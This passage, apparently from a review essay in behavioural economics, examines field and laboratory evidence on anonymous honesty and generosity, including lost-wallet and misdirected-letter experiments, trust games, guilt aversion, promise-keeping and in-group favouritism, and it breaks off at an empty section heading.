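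Stoop could still have missed a moderate effect of awareness. The two laboratory groups differed from the unaware households by about 7.5 percentage points, and he calculates that he would have needed 577 people in each group to detect a difference of that size. But an effect as large as the one in Las Vegas, where awareness apparently moved people from giving nothing to the usual laboratory pattern, would have been obvious.

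Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner sent letters containing cash to people whose laboratory behaviour they already knew. In *The external validity of giving in the dictator game* (2012), students in Cologne first divided €10 in a double-blind dictator game. Four or five weeks later, 27 of them received a letter from "grandma Sophia", congratulating her grandson Alexander on his school grades and enclosing €10. The researchers altered the address slightly and used the student's surname, so that the student would open the letter before discovering the mistake. In Bern, 75 former participants received a similar letter with 20 Swiss francs two years after their game.

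Of the 102 letters, 67 came back. People who had given something in the laboratory returned 72% of theirs, and people who had given nothing returned 50%. Giving was therefore linked to returning the letter, but only weakly. If the two choices had been unrelated, about 48% of people would have done both and 9% would have done neither, compared with the actual figures of 52% and 14%.

Half of the people who kept everything in a private dictator game went to some trouble to return a stranger's money. Franzen and Pointner do not claim that even those who gave in the game and returned the money care about others, since housemates may have seen the letter. They also report that in another of their experiments, dictators gave almost nothing when a random device concealed their decisions.

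### Seventeen thousand wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues ran a much larger test of honesty in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019). Their assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries, at the counters of banks, theatres, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and other public offices. The assistant said he had found the wallet around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left in a hurry without giving his name.

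Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and three business cards with a man's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. Cohn and colleagues counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and in none did money significantly lower it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, some wallets held $94.15:

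| Money in the wallet | Reported (three countries) | Laypeople's forecast (US) | Economists' forecast (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

The forecasts came from 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists. Neither group expected people to become more honest as honesty cost them more.

Cohn and colleagues looked for selfish explanations for the effect of money. The effect did not depend on whether other people or security cameras were present, or on how strict an American state's lost-property laws were. People surveyed did not expect a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98% of the money, so employees were not generally reporting wallets and keeping the cash.

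Two motives fit better. The first is concern for the owner's loss, which some employees evidently felt. In the same three countries, employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report a wallet with $13.45 if it had no key, and a key is valuable only to the owner. The second is what Cohn and colleagues call theft aversion, a reluctance to see oneself as a thief. People in the surveys said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, while the key made no reliable difference. The evidence for this motive is weaker because it comes from answers about an imaginary wallet.

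The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot easily produce these results. Suppose the employee and the owner are otherwise equally well off. If she keeps his $94.15, she gains that amount and he loses it, so she ends up $188.30 ahead of him. Keeping the money is then worth 94.15 − *b* × 188.30 to her, which is negative only if *b* is above one half, as it is for 40% of people in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population. Someone with a *b* of 0.25, the highest value they assume for anyone else, would report the wallet only if she thought the key and cards were worth more than $188 to the owner on top of the cash. Yet 72% reported it. Taking someone's money evidently bothers people more than just being richer than he is, which fits the finding that dictators leave recipients more when they have to take the money from them.

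### What a returned wallet measures

Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, with Switzerland at the top and China at the bottom, and the ranking drew more attention than the effect of money. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* that an email is only one way to be honest, since an employee might put the wallet somewhere safe and wait for the owner to come back. The researchers repeated the experiment with 496 wallets in ten Chinese cities and also checked whether they could recover the wallets. According to the Chinese news site NetEase, 27.4% of owners received an email, but the researchers recovered 77.8% of the wallets.

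Three of the original researchers replied, with supporting analyses in *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”*. They noted that the Chinese team had reproduced the main finding, since employees sent more emails about wallets with money. They also argued that an email is the better sign of honesty. Among recovered wallets that had contained money, some of the money was missing from 13% when the employee had not emailed and from 5% when the employee had. That difference was just short of statistical significance, but employees who had emailed were also clearly more likely to return everything in the wallet (88% against 64%).

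The Chinese team had also found that wallets with money were less likely to come back complete. The original researchers replied that cash can be stolen only from wallets that contain it. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which money had no effect on honesty, and 96% showed the same apparent drop.

The reply is convincing about the effect of money but less so about the ranking. Most of the recovered wallets whose finders had sent no email were complete, and leaving a wallet in a drawer with its cash untouched is not evidence of dishonesty. Countries may differ as much in how employees treat lost property as in how honest those employees are. In *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) adapted the wallet experiment for China and found that people's reasons for reporting differed somewhat from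 those that Cohn and colleagues had proposed.

Wallets are also an imperfect test of private honesty anywhere. The employee was at work, handling lost property may have been part of her job, and a passer-by had seen her accept the wallet. The checks on cameras and bystanders address why money made a difference, but an ordinary sense of duty could explain many of the reports of empty wallets.

### Gifts that others can see

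Charitable donations outside the laboratory are seldom as private as those in an envelope game. Franzen and Pointner describe a study at the University of Zurich, which asks its students every semester to give about 12 francs to a fund for students in need. Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier gave some of these students the same sum in class and asked for a donation. When the money was for the same fund, 80% gave something, and students who gave in class also tended to give when the university asked, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.4. Franzen and Pointner doubt that the donations in class were anonymous, since classmates could discuss them afterwards.

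They have the same doubt about a Chicago study in which 94.8% of graduating business students gave at least a dollar to the school's donation campaign. Stoop's working paper cites Adriaan Soetevent's 2005 field experiment in 30 churches as evidence that people give less when their gifts are more anonymous. High rates of charitable giving are therefore weak evidence of what people would do when no one is watching.

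### Why the field results differ

The experiments in which people did not know they were being studied line up as follows.

| Experiment | Whose money it was | What helping required | Who helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winking and Mizer, chips | The participant's | Approaching a stranger | 0% |
| Stoop, envelope | The addressee's | Posting or delivering it | About half |
| Franzen and Pointner, letter | The addressee's | Posting it | 66% |
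| Cohn and colleagues, $13.45 | The owner's | Writing an email | 51% |

Embarrassment might explain the pattern, since sharing chips means starting an awkward conversation, while returning a letter doesn't require speaking to anyone. Effort alone doesn't explain it, because walking to a postbox takes longer than holding out a chip. The participants may matter too, since people near a casino are not a cross-section of Dutch households.

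Whether the recipient is visible also doesn't seem to matter much. The man at the bus stop was a few steps away and received nothing, while the volunteer in Tilburg was only a name on an envelope. But what people know about the recipient can matter a great deal. In a 1977 British study that Franzen and Pointner cite, English households returned 88% of misdirected letters to a "Mr. Edwards" but only 55% of those to a "Mr. Singh".

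The clearest difference between the experiments is ownership. The bus-stop chips belonged to the person who had just accepted them, and the stranger had no claim to them and didn't know they existed, so keeping them disappointed nobody. The recipient could also easily have seen the chips as a piece of luck, without thinking about fairness, whereas an experimenter asks a dictator in a laboratory how much she wants to give. A letter or a wallet raises the question of fairness without an experimenter, because it has somebody else's name on it.

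If this is right, many people have internalised a rule against keeping what belongs to others, and they follow it even when no experimenter is watching. The field experiments give much less support to the idea that people want to share their own good luck with strangers. Confusion about payoffs cannot explain why people return letters, since anyone can see that they give up €10 by posting it to somebody else.

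Misplaced reciprocity is harder to judge. In Stoop's first round, 11 of the 20 unaware households that returned the money brought it to the volunteer's address in person, and he suggests that some may have hoped to meet him again. People who treat every stranger as a possible partner might also have shared the chips with a man standing at the same bus stop, and nobody did. But the argument from unequal errors depends on what people lose by cheating a future partner, and this man would never have known there was anything to share.

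## Trustworthy second movers and guilt

The people at the Las Vegas bus stop owed the man beside them nothing, but the second mover in a trust game, the trustee, has extra money only if a stranger took the risk of sending it. If people repay kindness from strangers they will never meet again, trustees should return some of the money.

A trustee's decision is also easier to interpret than most. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has to guess what her partner will do, but a trustee already knows what the trustor did. He moves last, so the trustor can't reward or punish him afterwards. He has little to misunderstand, because each dollar he returns costs him exactly a dollar. If he returns money, he may be repaying the trustor, or he may just be generous, as people can be in the dictator game.

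### Money sent and money returned

The standard version of the game comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Every participant got $10, the experimenters tripled whatever trustors sent, and the procedure was double-blind. Of 32 trustors, 28 sent more than $1, and 11 of those 28 got back more than they had sent, according to *Reciprocal Motives*. Berg and colleagues then repeated the game with new participants, who first saw the original results. The last row of the table comes from the economist James Cox's experiment, described below.

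| Experiment | Average sent | Average returned | Returned, as a share of the tripled sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, first run | $5.16 | $4.66 | 30% |
| Berg and colleagues, with earlier results shown | $5.36 | $6.46 | 40% |
| Cox | $5.97 | $4.94 | 28% |

In the first and third experiments, trustors lost money on average by trusting. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) notes that many other studies have found the same. Trustors did better when everybody had seen the earlier results, perhaps because trustees took those results as a guide to what people normally return.

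*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Trustees returned less if they were students, if the multiplier was lower, or if they played both roles. Dictators also give less when everybody plays both roles. The double-blind procedure had no significant effect, so trustees probably don't return money to impress the experimenter. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version with 84 games, attributed about 30% of the variation in trustworthiness to differences in experimental procedure. Small differences between the results of two trust experiments therefore mean little unless the procedures match.

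### Repayment or plain generosity

Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separated repayment from generosity by having different groups of students at the University of Arizona play three games:

1. In the ordinary trust game, 32 trustors could send money and 32 trustees could return it.
2. In a second game, 30 people could send money, which Cox tripled, but the recipients could not return any. Nobody could send money here as an investment.
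3. In a third game, 32 people received the same sums as the trustees in the first game, and their partners started with what the trustors there had kept. The partners had made no decision, so there was no kindness to repay.

First movers sent $5.97 in the trust game and $3.63 when the recipient could return nothing, so generosity accounts for about three fifths of what they sent. Second movers returned $4.94 on average, compared with $2.06 in the third game. By the same reasoning, generosity accounts for about two fifths of what they returned and repayment for the rest.

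The Fehr-Schmidt formula can explain the $2.06 but not the difference between the first and third games, because it depends only on the sums, which were identical in both. A trustee who receives three times a transfer of *s* is ahead of the trustor by 4*s*, and each dollar he returns narrows the gap by two. If his dislike of being ahead, *b*, is above one half, he returns 2*s*, which leaves them equal. Of the 13 trustees whose partners had sent all $10, three returned that equalizing amount, $20, and four returned nothing. Five of those 13 returned at least $10, compared with only one of the 13 people in the same position in the third game.

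The statistical support for repayment is mixed. A comparison of average returns was significant (p = 0.018), a test based on ranks was borderline (p = 0.061), and a test comparing the whole distributions found no significant difference (p = 0.219). The first two tests were one-sided, which makes it easier to reach significance.

A recent replication casts further doubt on the role of reciprocity. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, ran Cox's three games online with participants in the United States. First movers again sent less when they could get nothing back. But people who had received their money automatically did not return significantly less than trustees whose partners had chosen to send it. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, which had participants in three countries each play several games, had already reached a similar conclusion.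 It found that trustworthiness was mostly unconditional kindness and that reciprocity played a small part.

These results show that, without a control game, the money trustees return is poor evidence that they are repaying kindness. Some people may still repay it, since a null result can hide a modest effect. The results are a problem for strong reciprocity, and also for misplaced reciprocity, because a mind that treats strangers as future partners should care whether a stranger has just done it a favour.

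### A dislike of letting people down

A trustee may also return money because he thinks the trustor is counting on it. Economists call this **guilt aversion**, a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect. Suppose the trustee ends up with *x* after returning *r*, and believes that the trustor expects to get back *E*. His utility is

*U* = *x* − *g* × max(*E* − *r*, 0),

where *g* is his sensitivity to guilt. The second term is the amount by which he disappoints her, multiplied by how much each dollar of disappointment bothers him. If he returns what she expects or more, he feels no guilt.

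Suppose he holds 12 and thinks she expects 5. Returning nothing is worth 12 − 5*g* to him and returning 5 is worth 7, so returning 5 is better only if *g* is above 1. With *g* = 1.5, for example, returning nothing is worth 4.5. He has no reason to return more than 5, and if he thought she expected only 2, he would return 2. A trustee with *g* below 1 returns nothing, whatever she expects.

The formula is unusual because *E* is a belief about somebody else's belief. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a player only needs to know what everyone will end up with, whereas a guilt-averse player also has to judge what her partner expected.

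This helps explain why some dictators took $9 to leave a $10 game. Suppose a dictator thinks the recipient will expect $3 if he hears about the game. If she stays, she can give $3 and keep $7, or she can keep everything, which is worth 10 − 3*g* to her. If she leaves, the recipient never learns about the game and expects nothing, so she gets $9 without guilt. Leaving is her best choice if *g* is above one third. When the recipient would not find out either way, he expects nothing even if she stays, so her best choice is to stay and keep $10. Almost all dictators in that version did stay.

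### Promises

If people dislike disappointing others, a promise should change how they behave, because it raises the other person's expectations. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested this with students in Santa Barbara. The trustor could stay out, which gave each player $5, or go in. If she went in, the trustee chose between "Don't Roll", which gave him $14 and her nothing, and "Roll", which gave him $10 and her either $12 or nothing, depending on a die. Her chance of getting the $12 was five in six.

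The die hid the trustee's choice, so a trustor who ended up with nothing could not tell whether he had let her down or she had been unlucky, and the experimenters never told her. A guilt-averse trustee might still choose Roll, which costs him $4 and gives her $10 on average. If he thinks she puts the chance of Roll at *t*, he thinks she expects 10*t* dollars, and he chooses Roll if his sensitivity to guilt, *g*, multiplied by *t* is above 0.4. He needs a *g* above 0.4 if he thinks she is certain he will roll, and above 1.6 if he thinks she puts the chance at a quarter.

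Charness and Dufwenberg let trustees first send the trustor a non-binding message in some sessions and allowed no messages in others. They also ran the game with a higher payoff for staying out.

| Each player's payoff if the trustor stays out | Trustees choosing Roll, no messages | Trustees choosing Roll, with messages | Trustors going in, no messages | Trustors going in, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
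| $5 | 44% | 67% | 56% | 74% |
| $7 | 25% | 49% | 23% | 47% |

Messages from trustors to trustees did not help, and 39% of trustees who received one chose Roll. Promises from trustees did seem to matter. Of the trustees who wrote that they would roll, 79% did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. This comparison exaggerates the effect of promising, since people who already mean to roll have more reason to say so. Comparing sessions with and without messages avoids that problem.

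The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that messages will have no effect, because they don't change how much money anyone gets. Charness and Dufwenberg argue that a theory in which people repay kind intentions does even worse. If the trustor believes the trustee's promise, she expects to gain by trusting him, so her trust is less of a kindness and he has less reason to repay it.

They also asked trustees to guess how likely trustors thought Roll was, and paid them for accurate guesses. In every version of the game, trustees who chose Roll guessed higher on average than those who chose Don't Roll. In the basic version without messages, the average guesses were 54% and 40%.

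An outside audience does not seem to explain the results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind replication by other researchers, whose data were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

### Telling trustees what their partners expect

People's choices could instead influence their guesses. Someone who intends to roll for other reasons may assume that most people would do the same, and that trustors know this. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, and Charness and Dufwenberg accepted that their design couldn't rule it out.

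In *Testing guilt aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010) asked each recipient or trustor what she expected and showed her answer to her partner before he decided, so he didn't have to guess. Because recipients didn't know that their partners would see their answers, they had no reason to exaggerate. If people are guilt-averse, those whose partners expect more should give more.

Ellingsen and colleagues described the three experiments in a 2007 working paper. Students in Stockholm played a dictator game, and students in Bergen played either an ordinary trust game or the one with the die.

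| Game | Pairs | Correlation between what the partner expected and what she was given |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | −0.075 |
| Trust game | 88 | 0.085 |
| Trust game with a die | 44 | −0.071 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In the game with the die, 61% of trustees chose Roll, compared with 44% in the matching sessions in Santa Barbara. The partners of those who chose Roll had slightly lower expectations (42% on average) than the partners of those who didn't (46%). Each experiment is small enough to have missed a weak correlation. A rough calculation pooling all three puts the correlation between −0.14 and 0.13, so guilt is unlikely to be the main reason for generosity.

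The best reply concerns the method. *A Note on Testing Guilt Aversion* compared three ways of studying the motive in two experiments. Some people guessed what their partners expected, as in Santa Barbara. Others learned what their partners expected, as in Stockholm and Bergen. A third group said what they would do for each of a series of possible expectations. The first and third methods gave similar results. When expectations were low, people who learned their partner's expectation made the kind choice far more often than the other groups did, by 43 to 65 percentage points at an expectation of zero.

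Kindness to partners who expect nothing would weaken the correlation, which could explain why Ellingsen and colleagues found none. It isn't obvious why learning that a partner expects nothing would make people kinder to her. They may feel sorry for her or want to surprise her.

The third method varies the expectation for the same person, so false consensus can't produce the result. But someone who has to make a separate choice for every expectation may conclude that expectations ought to matter, just as 21 labelled boxes may encourage people to vary their contributions in a public goods game. The evidence for guilt comes from this method, which may therefore encourage the behaviour it is meant to test for. The evidence against guilt is also uncertain, because the method used to obtain it may bring in other feelings.

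Averages may also hide differences between people. van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues, in *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, combined three trust game studies and found that people reciprocate for different reasons, in very similar proportions across samples. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure of Belief–Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, assume that a trustee may feel both guilt and a wish to repay kind intentions. These motives can conflict when a trustor expects a large return. Guilt favors returning more, because she is easier to disappoint, while the wish to repay kindness favors returning less, because her trust was less of a gift. A correlation near zero could therefore come from people who care a good deal about expectations, though it is much simpler to suppose that most don't.

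### Whose promise counts

People might keep promises because they dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) separates this motive from concern about the other person's expectations. In Jena, 192 students exchanged short messages in pairs, and most promised to choose Roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one student in each pair to decide. The payoffs were the same as in Santa Barbara, but in euros, and the other player could not stay out.

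Before the decision, the computer gave half of these deciders a new partner. Those deciders knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier conversation, which showed whether someone else had promised that partner a roll. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched, so those who had been promised a roll should have been equally hopeful either way. If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others, a stranger's promise should influence deciders as much as their own.

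| Decider who had promised to roll | Partner's confidence, as the decider saw it (0 to 1) | Chose Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same partner | 0.80 | 73% |
| Got a new partner to whom somebody else had promised | 0.76 | 54% |
| Got a new partner with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Deciders thought that the partners in the first two rows were about equally hopeful, but they were 19 percentage points more likely to roll for the partner they had promised. The last two rows are equally strong evidence against the guilt explanation, because deciders realised that a partner with a promise was more hopeful than one without, but treated the two almost alike. The last row covers only 56 decisions, so a moderate effect of expectations remains possible.

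Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping promises as such. Talking to the partner doesn't explain the difference by itself, because deciders who kept their partner but had not promised rolled only 52% of the time. But they may have been less cooperative to begin with.

Two arguments favor guilt over a dislike of lying as the reason people keep promises. Charness and Dufwenberg observe that poker players bluff without remorse because nobody at the table expects the truth. That is easier to explain if lying troubles people only when it disappoints somebody. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), trustees who could send only a bare, ready-made promise or no message behaved much as they did when nobody could send messages. Someone who simply disliked breaking her word should have felt bound by a ready-made promise too. She may not have regarded it as her own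 word, though, and the experiment also found some support for a dislike of lying.

Vanberg's experiment is the stronger evidence because it changed who had made the promise while leaving expectations almost the same. Expectations may still play a part, but they can't be the only reason people keep promises.

### How far guilt reaches

Guilt aversion and commitment to one's word can both operate without an audience. In the Santa Barbara experiment, the trustor never learned what the trustee chose, and the trustee had nothing to gain by pleasing her. Both motives are therefore internalised on the definition used here.

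Guilt is a narrower motive than fairness because it depends on what a particular person expects. A guilt-averse trustee gives more to someone who feels entitled than to someone who has learned to expect little, regardless of what either of them needs. He also gives nothing to someone who, like the man on the phone in Las Vegas, doesn't know there is anything to give.

Unreasonable expectations are a problem for the formula, which implies that a trustee with *g* above 1 who holds 12 should hand over everything if his partner expects all of it. In the Stockholm dictator game, six recipients expected more than half the money. Excluding them moved the correlation from −0.075 to −0.008, so demanding partners don't explain why the experiment found no evidence of guilt.

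Lost wallets are even harder to explain by guilt. Suppose an owner expects to get her money back with probability *p*. An employee who keeps *M* gains *M* but disappoints her by *pM*, so he should report the wallet only if *g* is above 1/*p*. The owners' expectations are unknown, but members of the American public forecast that people would report 65% of wallets holding $13.45 and 55% of those holding $94.15. If owners were equally pessimistic, an employee would need a *g* of about 1.5 to report the first wallet and 1.8 to report the second. Employees should therefore have been less likely to report the fuller wallet, but in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues they were more likely to report it.

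Krasnow and Delton see the traveller who tips a waiter she will never meet again as an example of misplaced reciprocity, but guilt is a better explanation. Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that she tips because waiters in the United States expect about 15% and she would feel guilty about leaving less. Both explanations may be correct, since guilt could be what makes her tip, and she may feel it because people who disappointed their partners used to lose them.

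## How group membership changes anonymous generosity

**Parochial altruism** is generosity that is stronger towards members of one's own group. The explanations of one-shot cooperation make different predictions about when it should appear. Guilt aversion, for example, can produce it, because a guilt-averse person gives more to people who expect more from her, and people tend to expect more from members of their own group.

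If people are generous because generosity tends to come back to them, they should favour fellow group members only where the group could repay them. If groups whose members looked after one another outcompeted other groups, people may have come to value fellow members' welfare for its own sake, and should then favour them even when nobody in the group could know. If giving in the dictator game comes from confusion about the rules, there should be no favouritism, since dictators would misread the rules in the same way whoever the recipient was.

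Krasnow and colleagues complain that some researchers treat anonymous gifts as a product of group selection without showing that the givers favour their own group. They add that when people do favour their own group, it is because they expect fellow members to be generous in return.

### The size of the gap

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) combined 212 experiments in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* and found that people were more generous to their own group by 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. If choices follow a bell curve, a random person playing with a fellow member will be more generous than a random person playing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

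The gap was 0.19 in dictator games and similar situations but 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player's result depends on what the other does. In a social dilemma, a shared group also gives a player reason to expect cooperation. In *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* (Jansson and Eriksson, 2015), people played a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if the partner cooperates too. Players relied on what they heard about the partner's level of trust, and on what they heard the partner knew about theirs, even when the trust labels were arbitrary. The dictator figure is therefore a better guide to whether people care more about their own group.

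Nationality has a similar effect almost everywhere. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 18,411 people each made 12 decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time and no feedback. A player had 10 units of money, each worth what someone on the average wage in her country earned in two and a half minutes. She could give any number of them to her partner, who would receive double. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner, or a person of unstated nationality.

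People gave 41% of their units on average and favoured compatriots by 0.22 standard deviations. This favouritism was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations, and the difference was in the same direction in the other three. Most participants played for imaginary money, but paying a random selection of people in Brazil, India and Poland made no significant difference to how much they gave or how far they favoured compatriots.

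The theory of learned norms predicts differences between societies. Overall generosity ranged from 34% of the units in Japan to 49% in Bolivia, and was higher in nations with more egalitarian values and more fluid social relations. Favouritism towards compatriots hardly differed, and neither the rule of law nor religion predicted it. Romano and colleagues conclude that cultural evolution may explain how people treat strangers in general better than it explains why they prefer compatriots. But all their participants came from online survey panels, and earlier studies of less industrialised societies had found larger differences in favouritism.

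### Whether the recipient knows

Toshio Yamagishi, who also ran the impunity experiments, thought that people favour their own group to keep a good reputation within it. His theory of **bounded generalised reciprocity** holds that people expect group members to help one another, and expect that any member, not only the recipient, may return a favour. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of the field, contrasts this with theories in which people value fellow members' welfare more than outsiders'.

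Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, found a way to separate the two. They used minimal groups, which experimenters create from something trivial, such as which of two painters a person prefers. Each dictator then divided money with a recipient from her own group or the other one, under one of two conditions:

- With **common knowledge**, the dictator and the recipient both knew which group the other belonged to.
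- With **private knowledge**, the dictator knew the recipient's group, but the recipient did not know hers.

Dictators favoured their own group when both players knew they shared it (common knowledge), but not when only the dictator knew (private knowledge). A dictator who cares more about fellow members has the same reason to favour them in both conditions, since the recipient belongs to the same group and gains the same amount from each gift. The only difference is whether the recipient can judge the dictator as a fellow member. Mifune and Yamagishi (2015), in *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation*, found the same pattern among 92 non-students playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Under common knowledge, participants who were more afraid of negative evaluation favoured their group more.

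The games were anonymous, so a recipient who had done badly out of a fellow admirer of Klee could not tell which one was responsible. People who favoured their own group were therefore not calculating the effect on their reputation. Yamagishi and his colleagues think they follow a rule of thumb when they share a group with someone, and stop when the situation makes plain that it can't work. That is a form of misplaced reciprocity, and the fact that the favouritism stops counts against a fixed preference for one's own group.

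Guilt would produce the same result. Suppose a dictator with $10 thinks that a recipient will expect $4 from a fellow member and $3 from anybody else. If she is sensitive enough to guilt, she gives $4 to a fellow member who knows about their shared group and $3 to everybody else. If recipients don't know whether they share her group, they all expect the same amount, so she treats them alike. She would be acting on an internalised motive, not concern for her reputation. The link with fear of a bad opinion fits Yamagishi's explanation slightly better, but people who hate to disappoint others may also worry more about what others think.

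The finding also rests on small experiments. *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism* (Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi, 2010) repeated the private-knowledge condition, with each dictator peeling the label naming her own group off the envelope before the recipient saw it. Dictators again showed no favouritism. But the experiment had only about 30 dictators for each kind of recipient, and it would have needed about 435 for each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.19. Favouritism appeared when the computer screen showed a pair of painted eyes, which Mifune and colleagues read as a cue of being watched. Later meta-analyses found that such images don't increase generosity, so that part of the result deserves little weight.

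The better evidence is the meta-analysis, in which favouritism was stronger when the shared group was common knowledge than when only one player knew about it. This does not mean that favouritism disappears without common knowledge.

### Favouritism without common knowledge

Yamagishi's own group found a limit to the effect. Mifune and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Makimura and Yamagishi, the knowledge condition made no difference in groups whose members dealt with one another face to face. They argue that minimal groups are best for studying reactions to cues because nothing else about the group can interfere. Ruud Koopmans and Susanne Rebers, who think that strong reciprocity evolved through competition between cultural groups, argue that minimal groups are too unlike real ones to trigger it. If they are right, an experiment that groups people by their preference for Klee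 or Kandinsky can't show much about loyalty to a village or a nation.

The study of 42 nations also tested whether people favour compatriots for the sake of reputation. Participants knew that the researchers would publish half of their decisions on a website under a nickname and would not publish the other half. If reputation explained the favouritism, it should have appeared mainly in the public decisions. People gave slightly more in public to compatriots and others alike, and the gap between the two was the same. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) had already found that reputational concern increases cooperation with outsiders as well as with one's own group.

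This is weaker evidence against Yamagishi's theory than it looks. A nickname of two letters and two numbers gives nobody a reputation, and "private" meant only that the choice would not appear on the website. Participants may still have assumed that their compatriots knew they shared a country, and this is when Yamagishi expects favouritism. Participants also expected compatriots to give more, and those who expected this favoured them more, so expectations played some part.

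*Trait Negative Reputational Concerns Among In-Group Members and In-Group Favoritism in Minimal Groups* (Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune, 2022) compares hypothetical prisoner's dilemmas played by 176 people with and without their reputation at stake. When reputation was at stake, people who worried more about their standing in the group favoured the group more. Under anonymity, favouritism was unrelated to these worries. Anonymous favouritism therefore seems to have another source, and the obvious candidate is a preference for one's own group.

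### Two experiments in Papua New Guinea

In 2006 Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr published an experiment with indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea in which an observer could pay to punish a dictator who had treated a recipient unfairly. Observers punished more heavily when the victim came from their own group, whichever group the dictator belonged to. They had apparently internalised a fairness rule that protected their own people more than others, since a rule that applied equally to everyone should have led them to punish as heavily whoever the victim was.

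People react less predictably to unfairness they suffer themselves. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) note that some studies find that victims punish outsiders more harshly, others find that they punish members of their own group more harshly, and others find no difference.

Efferson and colleagues, including Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, ran the second experiment to test their models of evolution. The players belonged to two groups of farmers in the Western Highlands, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who lived about 30 kilometres apart. The groups knew of each other, but nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Bernhard had lived in the area for 15 years and spoke the language, so the team could explain the game without an interpreter.

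They played the same game as the simulated agents, in which the first mover sends money, the second sends money back, and both transfers double. Each player had five kina, about half of what a well-paid casual labourer earned in a day. Before learning what the first mover had sent, the second mover chose how much to send back for each possible amount, from zero to five kina. They played once, and each knew nothing about the other except their group.

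First movers sent more to their own group. For any given amount, the odds of sending more than that were 6.3 times as high with a fellow member as with an outsider. If a third of first movers sent more than two kina to outsiders, for example, about three quarters would have sent more than two to their own group. A standard conversion of this odds ratio puts the gap at about one standard deviation, or three times the average in the meta-analysis. There were only around 70 first movers, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger.

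First movers may have sent outsiders less because they expected less back, and that expectation would have been correct. Second movers sent back more the more they received, whichever group their partner belonged to. But they returned more than they had received to members of their own group, when they could, and less than they had received to members of the other group. As with trustees, hope of a return can't explain second movers' choices.

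Of the models that Efferson and colleagues simulated, only the one that combined repeated dealings inside groups with competition between groups regularly produced this pattern. The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler theory of misplaced reciprocity. Players knew each other's group, as in Yamagishi's common-knowledge condition. They might also expect to deal with fellow members again, unlike strangers from 30 kilometres away, so a mind built to look for repayment would have favoured fellow members too. Rejecting that explanation therefore depends on the simulations, in which repetition alone did not sustain cooperation. A version of the game in which second movers knew the first mover's group, but first movers did not know the second mover's, would be more informative.

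### Favouring one's own and harming others

When people treat their own group better than another, they could be favouring their own group or treating the other especially badly. To tell which, experimenters need to include a partner whose group the player doesn't know. Balliet and colleagues concluded that the difference comes from favouring one's own group. The study of 42 nations supports this, because people favoured compatriots but treated foreigners no worse than partners of unknown nationality.

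*Playing nice in the sandbox* is an exception. Its 344 participants played an investment game with a random partner, and later with members of their own group and another group, which the experimenters had formed from participants' tastes in painting. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.56 in the random partner, 0.57 in a member of their own group and 0.46 in a member of the other. They therefore trusted outsiders less than the random partner, but trusted fellow members about the same. Participants always played with the random partner first, so their trust may also have changed with experience, but that would not explain why it fell for only one of the groups.

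The two results may differ because participants saw the unlabelled partner differently. Before the painting test, he was just another participant in the same study. In the study of 42 nations, he appeared in a series of partners from various countries and may have seemed foreign. Raihani and Bshary suspected that students in ordinary one-shot games think of their partners as members of their own group, and the sandbox result suggests that this may be true. If so, some of the generosity in those games is favouritism towards the students' own group.

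These games are all poor tests of hostility, because the worst a player can do to an outsider is give him nothing. Romano and colleagues note this about their own study. People who cooperate with foreigners in a prisoner's dilemma might still pay to hurt them if the rules allowed it.

### What outsiders still receive

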